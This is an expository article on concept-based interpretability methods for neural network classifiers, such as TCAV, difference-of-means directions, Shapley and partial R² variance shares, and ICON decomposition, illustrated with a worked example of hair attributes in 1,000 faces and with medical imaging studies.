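Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The researcher collects examples of an attribute, such as striped textures, along with some random pictures, and fits a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1. The TCAV score is the share of a category's images $X_k$ for which the response is positive:

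$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Even a randomly chosen set of pictures yields a CAV. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues refit the CAV with different random pictures, typically 500 times. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the average expected from random directions.

The examples used to find an attribute's direction can come from outside the audit set, which can keep confounders out. In GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, the direction for red had a high score for "fire engine". *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) mentions that TCAV's colour examples were patches of noisy colour. These patches contain no ladders, so the direction for red cannot have picked up ladders from them, as an attribute-to-output model fitted to street photographs could. However,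 a patch of red looks nothing like a fire engine, so the response to the patch's direction may differ from the effect of repainting the vehicle.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on networks whose behaviour they could check. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and made four training sets that differed in how often the caption was wrong. After training a network on each set, they removed the captions from the test images. A network that relied on the caption should then lose accuracy. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture's direction had a high TCAV score in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the picture's score. The team also showed 50 people saliency maps, which mark the pixels that affect the logit most. From the maps, people correctly judged which of the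 two cues mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

This was a favourable case for TCAV because the caption and the picture occupy different pixels, so the team could make examples of captions alone by shuffling all the other pixels. Shuffling can't separate hair colour from hair length, because both are in the same pixels.

The score also discards the size of the response. An attribute that raises the logit by 0.01 in every image scores 100%, while one that raises it by 5 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.01 in the rest scores 50%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a measure could include magnitude, but they preferred a share because it is easy to interpret.

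Counting signs makes the score unstable when the response is close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures, but that the variance of the TCAV score need not fall at all. They warn that the score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, explain why more data may not help. If the true response is zero, even the smallest error determines the sign. They replace each yes-or-no value with a smooth one, $\Phi(\alpha S_k(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $\alpha$ sets its steepness. A response near zero then counts as about one half, and a very large $\alpha$ gives the original score.

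Schnoor and colleagues also question the practice of dividing a fixed set of examples among many CAVs and averaging their scores. Each CAV then has fewer examples and is noisier, so they recommend fitting one CAV to all of them. The average of $S_k(x)$ over the images also has no jump at zero and, unlike the smooth score, is in logits.

### Keeping the size of the response

Many attributes in medicine are quantities, such as the area of a cell's nucleus, and dividing images into those with and without the attribute wastes information. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, instead take the direction from a least-squares probe for the measurement itself. They then compute the directional derivative of the classifier's predicted probability for each test image and combine the results into a score:

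$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

Here $R^2$ comes from the regression, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the derivatives. Finally, they divide every attribute's score by the largest absolute score, so that the scores lie between −1 and 1.

Their classifier was a ResNet-101 that recognised tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue with 92.4% accuracy. They took six measurements of the nuclei in 300 patches of breast tissue and computed the responses on 300 other patches. Contrast within the nuclei had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a $Br$ of 0.25. A texture measure called correlation had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a $Br$ of −1, so moving towards higher correlation pushed the classifier away from "tumour". The Euler number, a measure of shape, had an unstable regression and a $Br$ close to zero. T-tests gave a p-value of 0.01 for its TCAV scores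 and 1.0 for its $Br$ scores.

$Br$ uses magnitudes, but its ratio $\hat\mu/\hat\sigma$ measures how consistent the responses are, not how large they are. If every derivative doubled, the ratio would stay the same. The −1 for the correlation measure means only that its score was the largest of the six in absolute value. Because $Br$ multiplies the ratio by $R^2$, it also mixes how well the layer encodes the attribute with how the output responds to it.

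Pfau and colleagues keep the size in a more direct way. They take a step of finite length $\alpha$ along the direction and record the change in the softmax probability $p_k$:

$$s_k(x) = p_k(h + \alpha v) - p_k(h)$$

Unlike a derivative, this measure accounts for any curvature in the later layers between the two points. The score for a whole dataset again uses only signs. It is the share of images with $s_k(x) \ge 0$, minus 0.5.

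To test the score on individual images, they trained a classifier on tissue images in which they had raised the contrast of the cancerous samples, so that it would learn to use contrast. They then adjusted the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction changed. Given a random pair of images, the finite-step score correctly picked the one more sensitive to contrast 92% of the time, compared with 45% for TCAV's derivative. These results came from an early layer where TCAV did unusually badly. At three later layers, TCAV was right for 68% to 70% of pairs, and the finite-step score was right for 83% to 91%.

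Pfau and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature, but a likelier explanation is how the test ranks images. It ranks them by their change in probability, which tends to be largest where the classifier is unsure. The finite-step score is itself a change in probability, whereas the version of TCAV in the comparison used the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the CAV, which ignores the gradient's length. Their own results also suggest that curvature is not the cause. When they increased the step from 0.1 to 1 and then to 10, the average response grew tenfold each time, as it would if the later layers were linear. Even with the step of 0.1, which is close to a derivative, the finite-step score ordered 81% of the pairs correctly.

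Their second improvement is a permutation test for significance. They shuffle the labels of the example images, fit a direction to the shuffled labels, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled directions whose dataset score is at least as extreme as the real one. As negative controls, they picked pairs that seemed unrelated, such as texture for "great white shark". TCAV's t-test gave a significant result at every layer for these pairs, while the permutation test with the finite-step score gave none after correction for multiple testing. Most of the gain came from changing the test. Before that correction, the finite-step score had a false-positive rate of 93% with a t-test and 13% with the permutation test. These rates are valid only if the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks, which nobody checked.

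The permutation test fails near the output if everything after the chosen layer is linear. Pfau and colleagues point out that a step in a given direction then has the same effect on every image, so the dataset score is always at one extreme or the other. Shuffled directions score just as extremely as real ones, so the test cannot detect anything.

### Splitting a category's weights

At the last layer before the logits, the gradient is simply the category's weight vector $w_k$. In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) split this vector into attributes:

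$$w_k = s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2 + \dots + s_n q_n + r$$

Each $q_i$ is the unit-length direction of a logistic probe for one attribute, each $s_i$ is a coefficient, and $r$ is the remainder. The team fitted probes for 660 objects and parts, such as wall and sofa, on about 30,000 images in which people had outlined them. For each category, their algorithm repeatedly adds the attribute that leaves the shortest remainder. The team required positive coefficients because they considered an object's absence harder to understand than its presence.

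Taking the dot product of both sides with an image's features, and adding the constant $b_k$, splits the logit in the same way:

$$z_k = s_1 (q_1 \cdot h) + \dots + s_n (q_n \cdot h) + r \cdot h + b_k$$

For one picture of a living room, wall contributed 24.8% of the score, sofa 9.3% and table 6.25%, while the remainder contributed 40.2%. The remainder averaged 65.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. Zhou and colleagues add that even a vast list of attributes might not reduce the remainder to zero, since the network may rely on visual features that people have no name for.

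*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* notes in 2022 that this method finds its directions in the same way as TCAV but uses them differently. A probe's weights suit the method because the vector $w_k$ is itself a set of weights for reading the features, and the method rewrites it as a combination of other such sets. The directions overlap, so the percentage an attribute gets depends on which others are on the list. For a picture that the network classified as a topiary garden, hedge contributed the most, at 21.0%, but tail contributed 6.6% and sheep 4.5%, perhaps because the hedges were shaped like animals. The method can describe the weights only with the 660 names available to it.

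### Reading an attribute and writing it

A probe's weights are designed to detect an attribute. Simulating a change in the attribute requires a different vector, the one by which the features change when the attribute does. Suppose a network has two features. Blond hair raises the first by 1, and bright lighting, which is unrelated to hair colour, raises both by 1. A probe for blond hair should subtract the second feature from the first to cancel the effect of lighting, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. But dyeing someone's hair blond changes the features by $(1, 0)$.

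Suppose the logit equals the second feature, so the classifier responds only to lighting. The logit falls by 0.71 per unit step along the probe's direction, as though blond hair counted against the category. It doesn't change along $(1, 0)$, which is correct because the classifier ignores hair colour.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, describe the general case with a model in which the features are

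$$h = \alpha s + \beta d$$

The vector $s$ is the encoding direction, along which the network represents the attribute, and $\alpha$ is how much of the attribute is present. The vector $d$ is a distractor, which stands for noise and everything else that varies between images. A decoding direction $w$ recovers $\alpha$ exactly if $w \cdot s = 1$ and $w \cdot d = 0$, because then $w \cdot h = \alpha$. The second condition depends on $d$ and not on $s$, so $w$ generally points in a different direction from $s$. In the example, $s = (1, 0)$, $d = (1, 1)$ and $w = (1, -1)$.

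Doumanoglou and colleagues use the decoding direction to find where in an image an attribute is present, and the encoding direction to measure how the prediction responds to it. Their method learns both directions in pairs, without labels. Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem when decoding mental states from brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder may give weight to a source with no relevant signal just to cancel noise that source shares with others.

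The standard remedy estimates the encoding direction from the covariance between the features and the probe's score, $w \cdot h$:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\text{cov}[h,\, w \cdot h]}{\text{var}[w \cdot h]}$$

One can also compute the direction directly from the labels. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proved that for a yes-or-no attribute this gives the difference of means, which is the average features of images with the attribute minus the average features of images without it. *FastCAV* (2025) uses the vector from the average features of all the images to the average features of those with the attribute, which points in the same direction.

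The main ways of fitting a direction differ in how they respond to the scale of the features, as well as in speed. Logistic regression fits the weights that best separate the two groups. Without a penalty, these weights depend on the features' units. Pahde and colleagues show that if one feature becomes 1,000 times larger, its weight becomes 1,000 times smaller, although the attribute now moves that feature 1,000 times as far. The difference of means grows with the feature, as it should. It also needs no tuning, and Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of 46 times.

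Ridge regression lies between a reading direction and a difference of means. Its solution is

$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} c$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, $c$ is the covariance of each feature with the attribute, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is the penalty (on a scale that divides the sum of squares by the number of images). With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares. When $\lambda$ is much larger than the entries of $\Sigma$, $w$ is nearly proportional to $c$, which for a yes-or-no attribute points along the difference of means. A researcher who tunes the penalty to make the probe more accurate therefore changes the measured response as well.

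Pahde and colleagues demonstrated the consequences using a simple classifier with weights $(1, -1)$ and an attribute whose encoding direction was $(1, 1)$. These vectors are at right angles, so the true response is zero. Pahde and colleagues then rotated the unrelated variation in the data. The difference of means gave a response of zero at every angle, but the weights of a support vector machine, the type of linear classifier most often used for CAVs, gave responses that changed with the angle.

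They also trained three networks on synthetic pictures of birds in which a single part, such as the wing or beak, defined each of ten species, and all the other parts were random. Each network had to use the defining part, so TCAV scores should be far from 0.5. With the difference of means, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible for all three networks. With four kinds of linear probe, they reached that maximum only for the ResNet-18. Their measure, $|\text{TCAV} - 0.5|$, would also be at its maximum for a direction with the wrong sign for every image, but their sensitivity maps suggest that the wrong signs came from the probes. In the VGG-16 network, for instance, the probe's direction for a wing produced a negative response overall.

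They recommend probe weights for detecting whether an attribute is present, and the difference of means for measuring or changing what the network does with it. The second recommendation assumes that the distractors are independent of the attribute. The random parts of the synthetic birds made this roughly true. It often isn't true in ordinary photographs, and then the difference of means also includes whatever tends to accompany the attribute.

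### The 1,000 faces with two features

The invented set of 1,000 faces shows how much this matters. Long hair raises that classifier's logit by 3, colour has no effect, and blond faces have long hair more often than others. Suppose the classifier's last layer has two relevant features. The first is hair length, recorded without noise as 1 for long hair and 0 otherwise. The second is hair colour, recorded as 1 for blond and 0 otherwise, plus random noise with variance 0.16. The gradient of the logit with respect to these features is $(3, 0)$ for every face.

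The least-squares weights for colour follow from the covariances. The variance of hair length is 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.2496, and that of the colour feature is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The covariance between hair length and colour is 0.16 − 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.064. The weights are therefore

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2496 & 0.064 \\ 0.064 & 0.32 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0.064 \\ 0.16 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.135 \\ 0.473 \end{pmatrix}$$

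The probe gives hair length a positive weight because the colour feature is noisy and long hair makes a face more likely to be blond. This weight improves the probe but also tilts its direction towards a feature that the classifier uses. Scaled to length 1, the direction is (0.27, 0.96), so a unit step along it raises the logit by 3 × 0.27 = 0.82.

| Direction for "blond" | Vector before scaling | Rise in logit per unit step |
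|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (0.135, 0.473) | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression (with normal noise) | (1.79, 6.25) | 0.83 |
| Difference of means | (0.4, 1) | 1.11 |
| True effect of dyeing the hair | (0, 1) | 0 |

The direction labelled "blond" points partly towards long hair, so the response is positive for every face and the TCAV score for blond hair is 100%, although colour has no effect on the classifier. Refitting the direction on other samples of the same kind would nearly always give 100% again, and the result would pass the t-test for significance. Measuring the response to a finite step doesn't help either, because the last layer is linear.

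The difference of means is less accurate than the probe. The average features of blond and other faces differ by 0.4 in hair length and by 1 in colour. Without scaling to length 1, a step of (0.4, 1) raises the logit by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. This equals the slope that the attribute-to-output model gave when colour was its only attribute. The two agree whenever the logit is linear in the features, because the response to the difference of means is then the difference between the two groups' average logits. At the last layer, this direction therefore gives no more information than a comparison of average logits, and it has the same omitted-variable bias.

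If the colour feature had no noise, the least-squares weights would be $(0, 1)$, because hair length could no longer improve the prediction. The probe would then give the correct response of 0, while the difference of means would still give 1.11. So probe weights can be safer when a confounder has its own feature and the layer encodes the attribute precisely. The difference of means is safer when the other things that vary are unrelated to the attribute, as lighting was in the earlier example.

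Splitting the weight vector $(3, 0)$ into attributes gives the right answer if hair length is on the list, because its direction, $(1, 0)$, accounts for the whole vector and leaves nothing for colour. If the list contains only colour, with its least-squares direction, colour gets a coefficient of 0.82. The remainder is then 96% as long as the original vector, which is a clear sign that the list is missing something.

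If hair length and colour are uncorrelated in the audit set, the least-squares direction and the difference of means both point along $(0, 1)$, and both responses are 0. The TCAV score is then close to meaningless. In any real sample, a small chance correlation would tilt the direction one way or the other, and the score would be either 0% or 100% because all the faces have the same gradient. The average response would stay close to zero.

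A researcher can remove the correlation by choosing which faces to use when fitting the direction. There are only 40 blond faces with short hair, so a balanced set would have 40 faces of each of the four kinds, or 160 in all. This requires labels for hair length, and it doesn't correct for confounders that nobody has labelled.

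## Dividing the credit among correlated attributes

Fitting the colour direction on a balanced set of faces removed the false response but used only 160 of the 1,000 faces. A regression on both labels can instead correct for the correlation using every face. Researchers who run this regression usually also want to know how much of the classifier's output each attribute accounts for, so they divide the regression's $R^2$ among the attributes. When attributes are correlated, there are several reasonable ways to do this, and they can give different answers about whether an attribute matters at all.

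### Why shared variance has no owner

Suppose a logit depends on two attributes with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The attributes have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and correlation $\rho$. Together they explain a variance of

$$\beta_1^2\sigma_1^2 + \beta_2^2\sigma_2^2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2\sigma_1\sigma_2\rho$$

Each of the first two terms involves one attribute. The last term involves both, and it exists only because they are correlated.

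If the invented classifier instead added 1 to the logit for blond hair and still added 3 for long hair, long hair's own term would be 2.25, blond hair's would be 0.16 and the joint term would be 0.38. The joint term arises because faces with blond hair often have long hair too. It would be zero for the same classifier in a set of faces where hair colour and length were uncorrelated. The data do not determine how to divide it between the two attributes, and it is more than twice as large as blond hair's own term. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) reviews decades of proposals and predicts that statisticians will never agree on one.

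### Marginal, partial, sequential and Shapley shares

An attribute's marginal $R^2$ is the $R^2$ of a model that contains only that attribute, so it measures how well the attribute alone predicts the output. Computing it requires no labels for the other attributes. Variance shared by several attributes counts in full toward each one, so the marginal values can add up to more than the $R^2$ of the model that contains all the attributes.

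Partial $R^2$ here means the drop in $R^2$ when one attribute is removed from the model that contains them all. Many statisticians call this the squared semipartial correlation. An attribute with a coefficient of zero gets a share of zero, as it should if the classifier ignores it. But variance that the other attributes could also explain is not credited to any attribute, so the shares usually add up to less than the total $R^2$. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* describes measures of this kind as showing "model necessity", which differs from how strongly the prediction responds to a variable.

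Sequential sums of squares come from adding the attributes to the model one at a time and crediting each with the increase in explained variance. These shares always add up to the total explained variance, but they depend on the order in which the attributes are added. Grömping considers this dependence unacceptable except in the rare cases where the attributes have a natural order.

Shapley $R^2$ averages the sequential shares over all possible orders. With $p$ attributes, attribute $j$ gets

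$$\sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\left[R^2(S \cup \{j\}) - R^2(S)\right]$$

where the sum runs over all sets $S$ of the other attributes. The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) notes that Lindeman and colleagues had already arrived at it for regression in 1980 by averaging over orders. The shares add up to the total and don't depend on an order. With two attributes, each one's Shapley share is simply the average of its marginal and partial $R^2$. With 30 attributes, an exact calculation takes more than a billion regressions.

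The table applies these measures to the original classifier, which ignores colour, and to the altered one.

| Measure | Ignores colour: long hair | Ignores colour: blond | Blond adds 1: long hair | Blond adds 1: blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.692 | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.204 |
| Partial | 0.621 | 0 | 0.532 | 0.038 |
| Sequential, length first | 0.692 | 0 | 0.698 | 0.038 |
| Sequential, colour first | 0.621 | 0.071 | 0.532 | 0.204 |
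| Shapley | 0.656 | 0.035 | 0.615 | 0.121 |
| Both attributes together | 0.692 | | 0.736 | |

For the original classifier, colour has a marginal share of 0.071, a partial share of 0 and a Shapley share of 0.035. The Shapley share is wrong if the question is whether dyeing the hair would change the logit. Using more faces would not correct it, because the formula gives colour half of the variance it can predict through its correlation with hair length. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) shows that an unused variable with a correlation of $\rho$ to the one used gets $\rho^2/2$ of the explained variance. Here $\rho$ is 0.32, so colour gets about 5% of the explained variance of 0.692, or 0.035.

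An attribute with a zero coefficient may still deserve some credit, because one variable may act through another, as Grömping (2007) points out in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*. Suppose a classifier responds only to hair length, and the audit set has labels for both sex and hair length. Sex will have a coefficient of zero. But sex influences how people wear their hair, so the classifier treats men and women differently, and a share of zero would mislead someone checking it for fairness. A regression cannot distinguish this case from one where the attribute has no influence on anything. Grömping therefore regards the Shapley share's even division of credit as a precaution when the causal structure is unknown. The precaution makes less sense for aggregate dependence as defined earlier, which concerns changing only the attribute.

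Proportional shares are a compromise that also averages over orders, but gives more weight to those in which the weak attributes come last. They add up to the total and are zero for an attribute with a coefficient of zero. For the altered classifier, they are 0.687 for long hair and 0.049 for blond hair. Cho and Joseph give a more extreme example, in which the output is $x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$ and the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_3$ is 0.9. The nearly irrelevant $x_3$ has a Shapley share of 20% and a proportional share of 0.00005%. However, in Grömping's simulations with 100 observations, proportional shares varied distinctly more from sample to sample than Shapley shares when the variables were positively correlated.

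All of these shares also depend on how common an attribute is. If only 1% of the faces had long hair, the share for long hair in the original classifier would fall from 0.69 to 0.08, although long hair would still raise the logit by 3. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, proposes using such shares to judge a variable's practical effect, or "oomph". They are suitable for identifying what drives most of the variation in a given collection, but a rare attribute with a large effect needs its coefficient reported as well.

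### Near-copies

The measures diverge further as the correlation grows. In the variant of the example where 95% of blond faces and 5% of the others have long hair, the correlation is 0.86. Long hair's partial $R^2$ falls from 0.62 to 0.16, although the classifier has not changed, because colour now predicts most of the variation in hair length. Colour has a Shapley share of 0.22 even though the classifier does not use it. The regression coefficients are still 3 and 0 on average, but their standard errors are almost twice what they would be without the correlation.

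When two attributes have a correlation of 1, the data cannot separate their effects. Partial $R^2$ is then zero for both, even if together they explain the output perfectly. Shapley shares split the credit equally among the copies, so each share shrinks as more copies are listed. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) shows that when a variable has many perfect copies, its Shapley value approaches zero. An audit that lists "blond", "fair hair" and "light hair" separately could therefore make hair colour look minor by either measure. Treating the three labels as one group avoids this.

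### Regressing the features on all the attributes

The same correction works inside the network. The earlier methods found the direction for blond hair by considering colour alone. Instead, one can regress each feature on all the labelled attributes together:

$$h_j \approx w_{0j} + w_{1j}\,\text{long hair} + w_{2j}\,\text{blond}$$

The coefficients $w_{2j}$, taken over all the features $j$, form the direction for blond hair.

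In the example with two features, the first feature records hair length exactly, so its coefficients are 1 for long hair and 0 for blond. The second records colour plus noise, so its coefficients are 0 and 1. The direction for blond hair is therefore $(0, 1)$. The gradient of the original classifier's logit is $(3, 0)$, so the response to blond hair is $3 \times 0 + 0 \times 1 = 0$, which is correct. The direction for long hair is $(1, 0)$, so the response to long hair is 3.

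With colour as the only attribute, the same regression gives $(0.4, 1)$, the difference of means that produced the false response of 1.11. The joint regression is thus a difference of means with the other labelled attributes held constant. It uses all 1,000 faces but, like any regression, can have omitted-variable bias, here from unlabelled attributes.

### ICON

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a method for auditing whole networks for shortcuts, which are properties that a network relies on only because they were correlated with the right answer in training. They criticise linear probes and CAVs for scoring one attribute at a time, because each score then also reflects whatever is correlated with that attribute. ICON ("independent canonical concept") instead estimates how much of the variance in a layer's features is associated with each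 attribute, given all the others.

The researcher puts the features of all the audit images in a table $H$ and the labels in a table $C$. Besides the attributes, $C$ includes the outcome, which is the true category or quantity that the network was trained to predict. The researcher then scales every column to mean 0 and variance 1.

A layer can have thousands of features and an audit set only hundreds of images, so ICON first condenses both tables by partial least squares. This method looks for weights $u$ on the features and $v$ on the labels, both of length 1, that maximise

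$$\text{Cov}(Hu,\, Cv)$$

The result is a weighted sum of features, $\tilde h = Hu$, and a weighted sum of labels that vary together as much as possible. The procedure then subtracts from the feature table and the label table the part that each table's own weighted sum accounts for, and looks for the next pair. It stops when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the two tables.

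Each $\tilde h$ may still go with several correlated labels. ICON ranks the labels by their squared weights in $v$ and adds them to a regression for $\tilde h$ in that order, so the label with the largest weight takes all the variance it shares with the others. If label $k$ adds $\Delta_{ik}$ to the explained variance of the $i$th weighted sum, its share of the layer is

$$\text{Imp}_k = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \gamma_i \rVert^2 \, \Delta_{ik}}{\text{Var}(H)}$$

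where $\gamma_i$ lists the slopes of the features on that weighted sum and $\text{Var}(H)$ is the total variance of the features. Whatever remains is the unexplained share. All the shares of a layer add up to 1, which makes layers comparable.

The logit is a single "feature", so there is only one pair, and the weights in $v$ are proportional to each label's correlation with the logit. ICON then reduces to sequential $R^2$ with the most strongly correlated label first. If we leave out the outcome for simplicity, ICON assigns 0.69 to long hair and 0 to blond hair for the original 1,000 faces, and leaves 0.31 unexplained.

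### Simulated images

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on small synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. Of 100 candidate attributes, only 15 affected the pictures. Another 60 had no effect but were each correlated with one of those 15. The team trained 90 convolutional networks and computed each attribute's true share of a layer's variance by setting that attribute to different values and measuring the effect. Each method then estimated the shares from 500 images and 30 of the attributes. The error was half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares, after rescaling each set to add up to 1, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

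| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal $R^2$) |
| One before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial $R^2$) |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial $R^2$) |

As expected, the probes did badly because they credited unused attributes that were correlated with used ones. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, this credit grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with probes, but by at most 20% with ICON. Partial $R^2$ wasn't sensitive to the correlation either, but it gave even uncorrelated, irrelevant attributes three to seven times as much credit as ICON did. Much of this is probably due to chance, since any extra variable improves the fit slightly in a sample of 500. The seven alternatives did not include a version of partial $R^2$ that corrects for this.

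The comparison with probes and CAVs is somewhat unfair, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge, because those scores were not meant to be shares of variance. The logit result matters most for aggregate dependence. Two layers before the logit, 72% to 84% of the true credit belonged to attributes that were visible in the picture but irrelevant to the prediction, compared with 1% to 2% at the logit. An accurate account of an inner layer therefore mostly describes what the network encodes. At the logit, ordinary partial $R^2$ was as good as ICON.

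### An artefact the network had never seen

The second test used 24,536 photographs of skin conditions in nine diagnostic classes. The team made versions of the dataset with a synthetic microscope artefact pasted into 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures, and trained a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on each. Removing the artefact from the test images lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on how much the network had learned to use it. In the logits, the artefact's share of the credit ICON gave to all 18 artefacts and classes rose from about 0% for the network trained without it to 43%.

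In the more demanding test, Rane and colleagues checked whether a method would wrongly credit the artefact in the network trained without it. They audited this network on images in which the artefact's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, linear probes gave the artefact up to 12% of the credit, and its share grew with the correlation. ICON always gave it less than 1%.

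They repeated this with a timestamp that no network had seen in training, pasted only into pictures that also had the microscope artefact. ICON again stayed below 1%. TCAV scores computed using a probe's direction varied between 0.5% and 11% across audit sets, while those computed using the difference of means stayed at about 9%.

Both tests assume that a network's output is unaffected by anything absent from its training images. A pasted object could still affect the output by covering part of the skin or resembling something the network did learn. But the probe's score rose with the correlation in the audit set while the network stayed the same, so no property of the network could explain the rise.

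### Brain scans

In the third test, the correct answer was unknown. Rane and colleagues trained a network to tell binge drinkers from people who never binge, using brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. They audited it with 30 attributes, such as sex, income and scanner settings. ICON attributed about 40% of the logit's variance to sex, more than to any other attribute, and almost none to actual binge drinking once sex was in the model. The probe also ranked sex highly, along with drinking itself and several health measures.

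To check this, they retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell to 53.3%, eliminating about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing. This is good evidence that the original task could be solved largely by inferring sex, but it is less direct evidence about the original network, because retraining produced a different one.

Another network estimated people's age from their scans, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the estimates to true age and less than 1% to all other attributes combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. The 77% mostly reflects the network's accuracy, because at a single output ICON gives the leading label its full marginal $R^2$. The result for the other attributes is more useful, because researchers want to use the gap between estimated and true age as a sign of disease, and the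 30 attributes explained less than a twentieth of the variation that age left over.

The probe, by contrast, ranked employment status, sex and household income among the top attributes after age. To decide between the methods, the team tested whether the estimate still varied with each of eight attributes once age and the other seven were held constant. Three attributes were significant, and they were ICON's top three after age, although one of them, reaction time in a card game, was also third on the probe's list, and blood pressure only narrowly missed the threshold of 0.00625, with a p-value of 0.0065. None of the three attributes that only the probe had ranked highly was significant.

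### What the ordering rule can get wrong

ICON has a low rate of false alarms because it assigns shared variance to the strongest label. Rane and colleagues present this as a convention suited to screening, since no way of dividing the variance is uniquely right. It has drawbacks that their tests were not designed to reveal.

ICON can hide a real dependence. In the earlier example, 95% of blond people and 5% of the others have long hair. If the classifier adds 2 to the logit for long hair and 2 for blond hair, the effects are equal, but ICON gives long hair 0.67 and blond hair 0.05 because long hair has a very slightly higher correlation with the logit. Another sample of 1,000 faces could easily reverse these figures. Grömping makes the same objection to letting the data choose one order, which can produce "quite arbitrary allocations". In this example, the Shapley shares would be 0.36 and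 0.35, and the regression coefficients would both be 2.

The effect also appears at weaker correlations. In the layer with two features, hair length accounts for all of one feature and colour for half of the other, so changing length alone would produce 50% of the layer's variance and changing colour alone would produce 25%. On the original 1,000 faces, where the correlation is only 0.32, ICON's steps give 64% for length and 13% for colour. Partial $R^2$ gives 45% and 22%.

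The rule can also give credit to an attribute that the classifier ignores. Suppose a logit is the sum of two uncorrelated attributes, such as hair length and earrings, plus noise, each with variance 1. Suppose sex, which the classifier ignores, has a correlation of 0.6 with both attributes. Sex alone explains 48% of the logit's variance, while hair length and earrings explain 33% each. ICON therefore puts sex first and gives it 72% of all the credit, although its partial $R^2$ is zero. This could not happen in the simulated images, because each unused attribute was correlated with only one attribute that affected the picture.

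The outcome is one such label. If a network is accurate, its logit will usually correlate more strongly with the outcome than with any shortcut. The variance that the outcome and a shortcut share is then credited to the outcome, so the shortcut's contribution looks too small.

Rane and colleagues state three limits of ICON. It misses attributes that a layer encodes nonlinearly, its unexplained share doesn't separate these from attributes missing from the list, and it cannot identify the missing attributes. They also leave open the question of when ICON's shares have a causal meaning, and they recommend following up every suspected attribute with a separate test. Comparing ICON's shares with the coefficients and partial $R^2$ from the same labels is an easy precaution, because a large disagreement shows that the result depends on the ordering rule.

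### How many images

In the simulation, ICON's error levelled off at about 0.2 with about 250 images, while partial $R^2$ in the layer before the logit needed about 5,000 to do as well. Needing fewer images is an advantage where labels are scarce, as in medicine. But since more data didn't reduce ICON's remaining error, it is probably a bias, and the ordering rule is a likely source.

Partial least squares can give similar weights from sample to sample even when those weights are wrong. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, simulated pairs of tables with a known relationship and found that this often happened when there were few observations. The weights leaned towards the first principal component, the direction in which a table varies most, whether or not it was related to the other table. For a true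 correlation of 0.3, the related method of canonical correlation analysis needed about 50 observations for every column in the two tables, and partial least squares generally needed more.

By that standard, 500 images are far too few for a layer with 2,048 features. The problem was less severe in the simulated networks, where Rane and colleagues measured ICON's error against the truth and found it moderate. Attributes that a layer encodes strongly need fewer samples than the weak links between brain and behaviour that Helmer and colleagues considered. For a weakly encoded attribute, a few hundred images may give a share of the credit that is stable but wrong. The problem hardly arises at the logit, where there is one output and a few dozen labels.

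### Balancing the audit set

If the attributes are uncorrelated, their marginal, partial, sequential and Shapley shares are all the same, so no convention is needed for dividing the credit. Choosing or reweighting the images can make the attributes uncorrelated.

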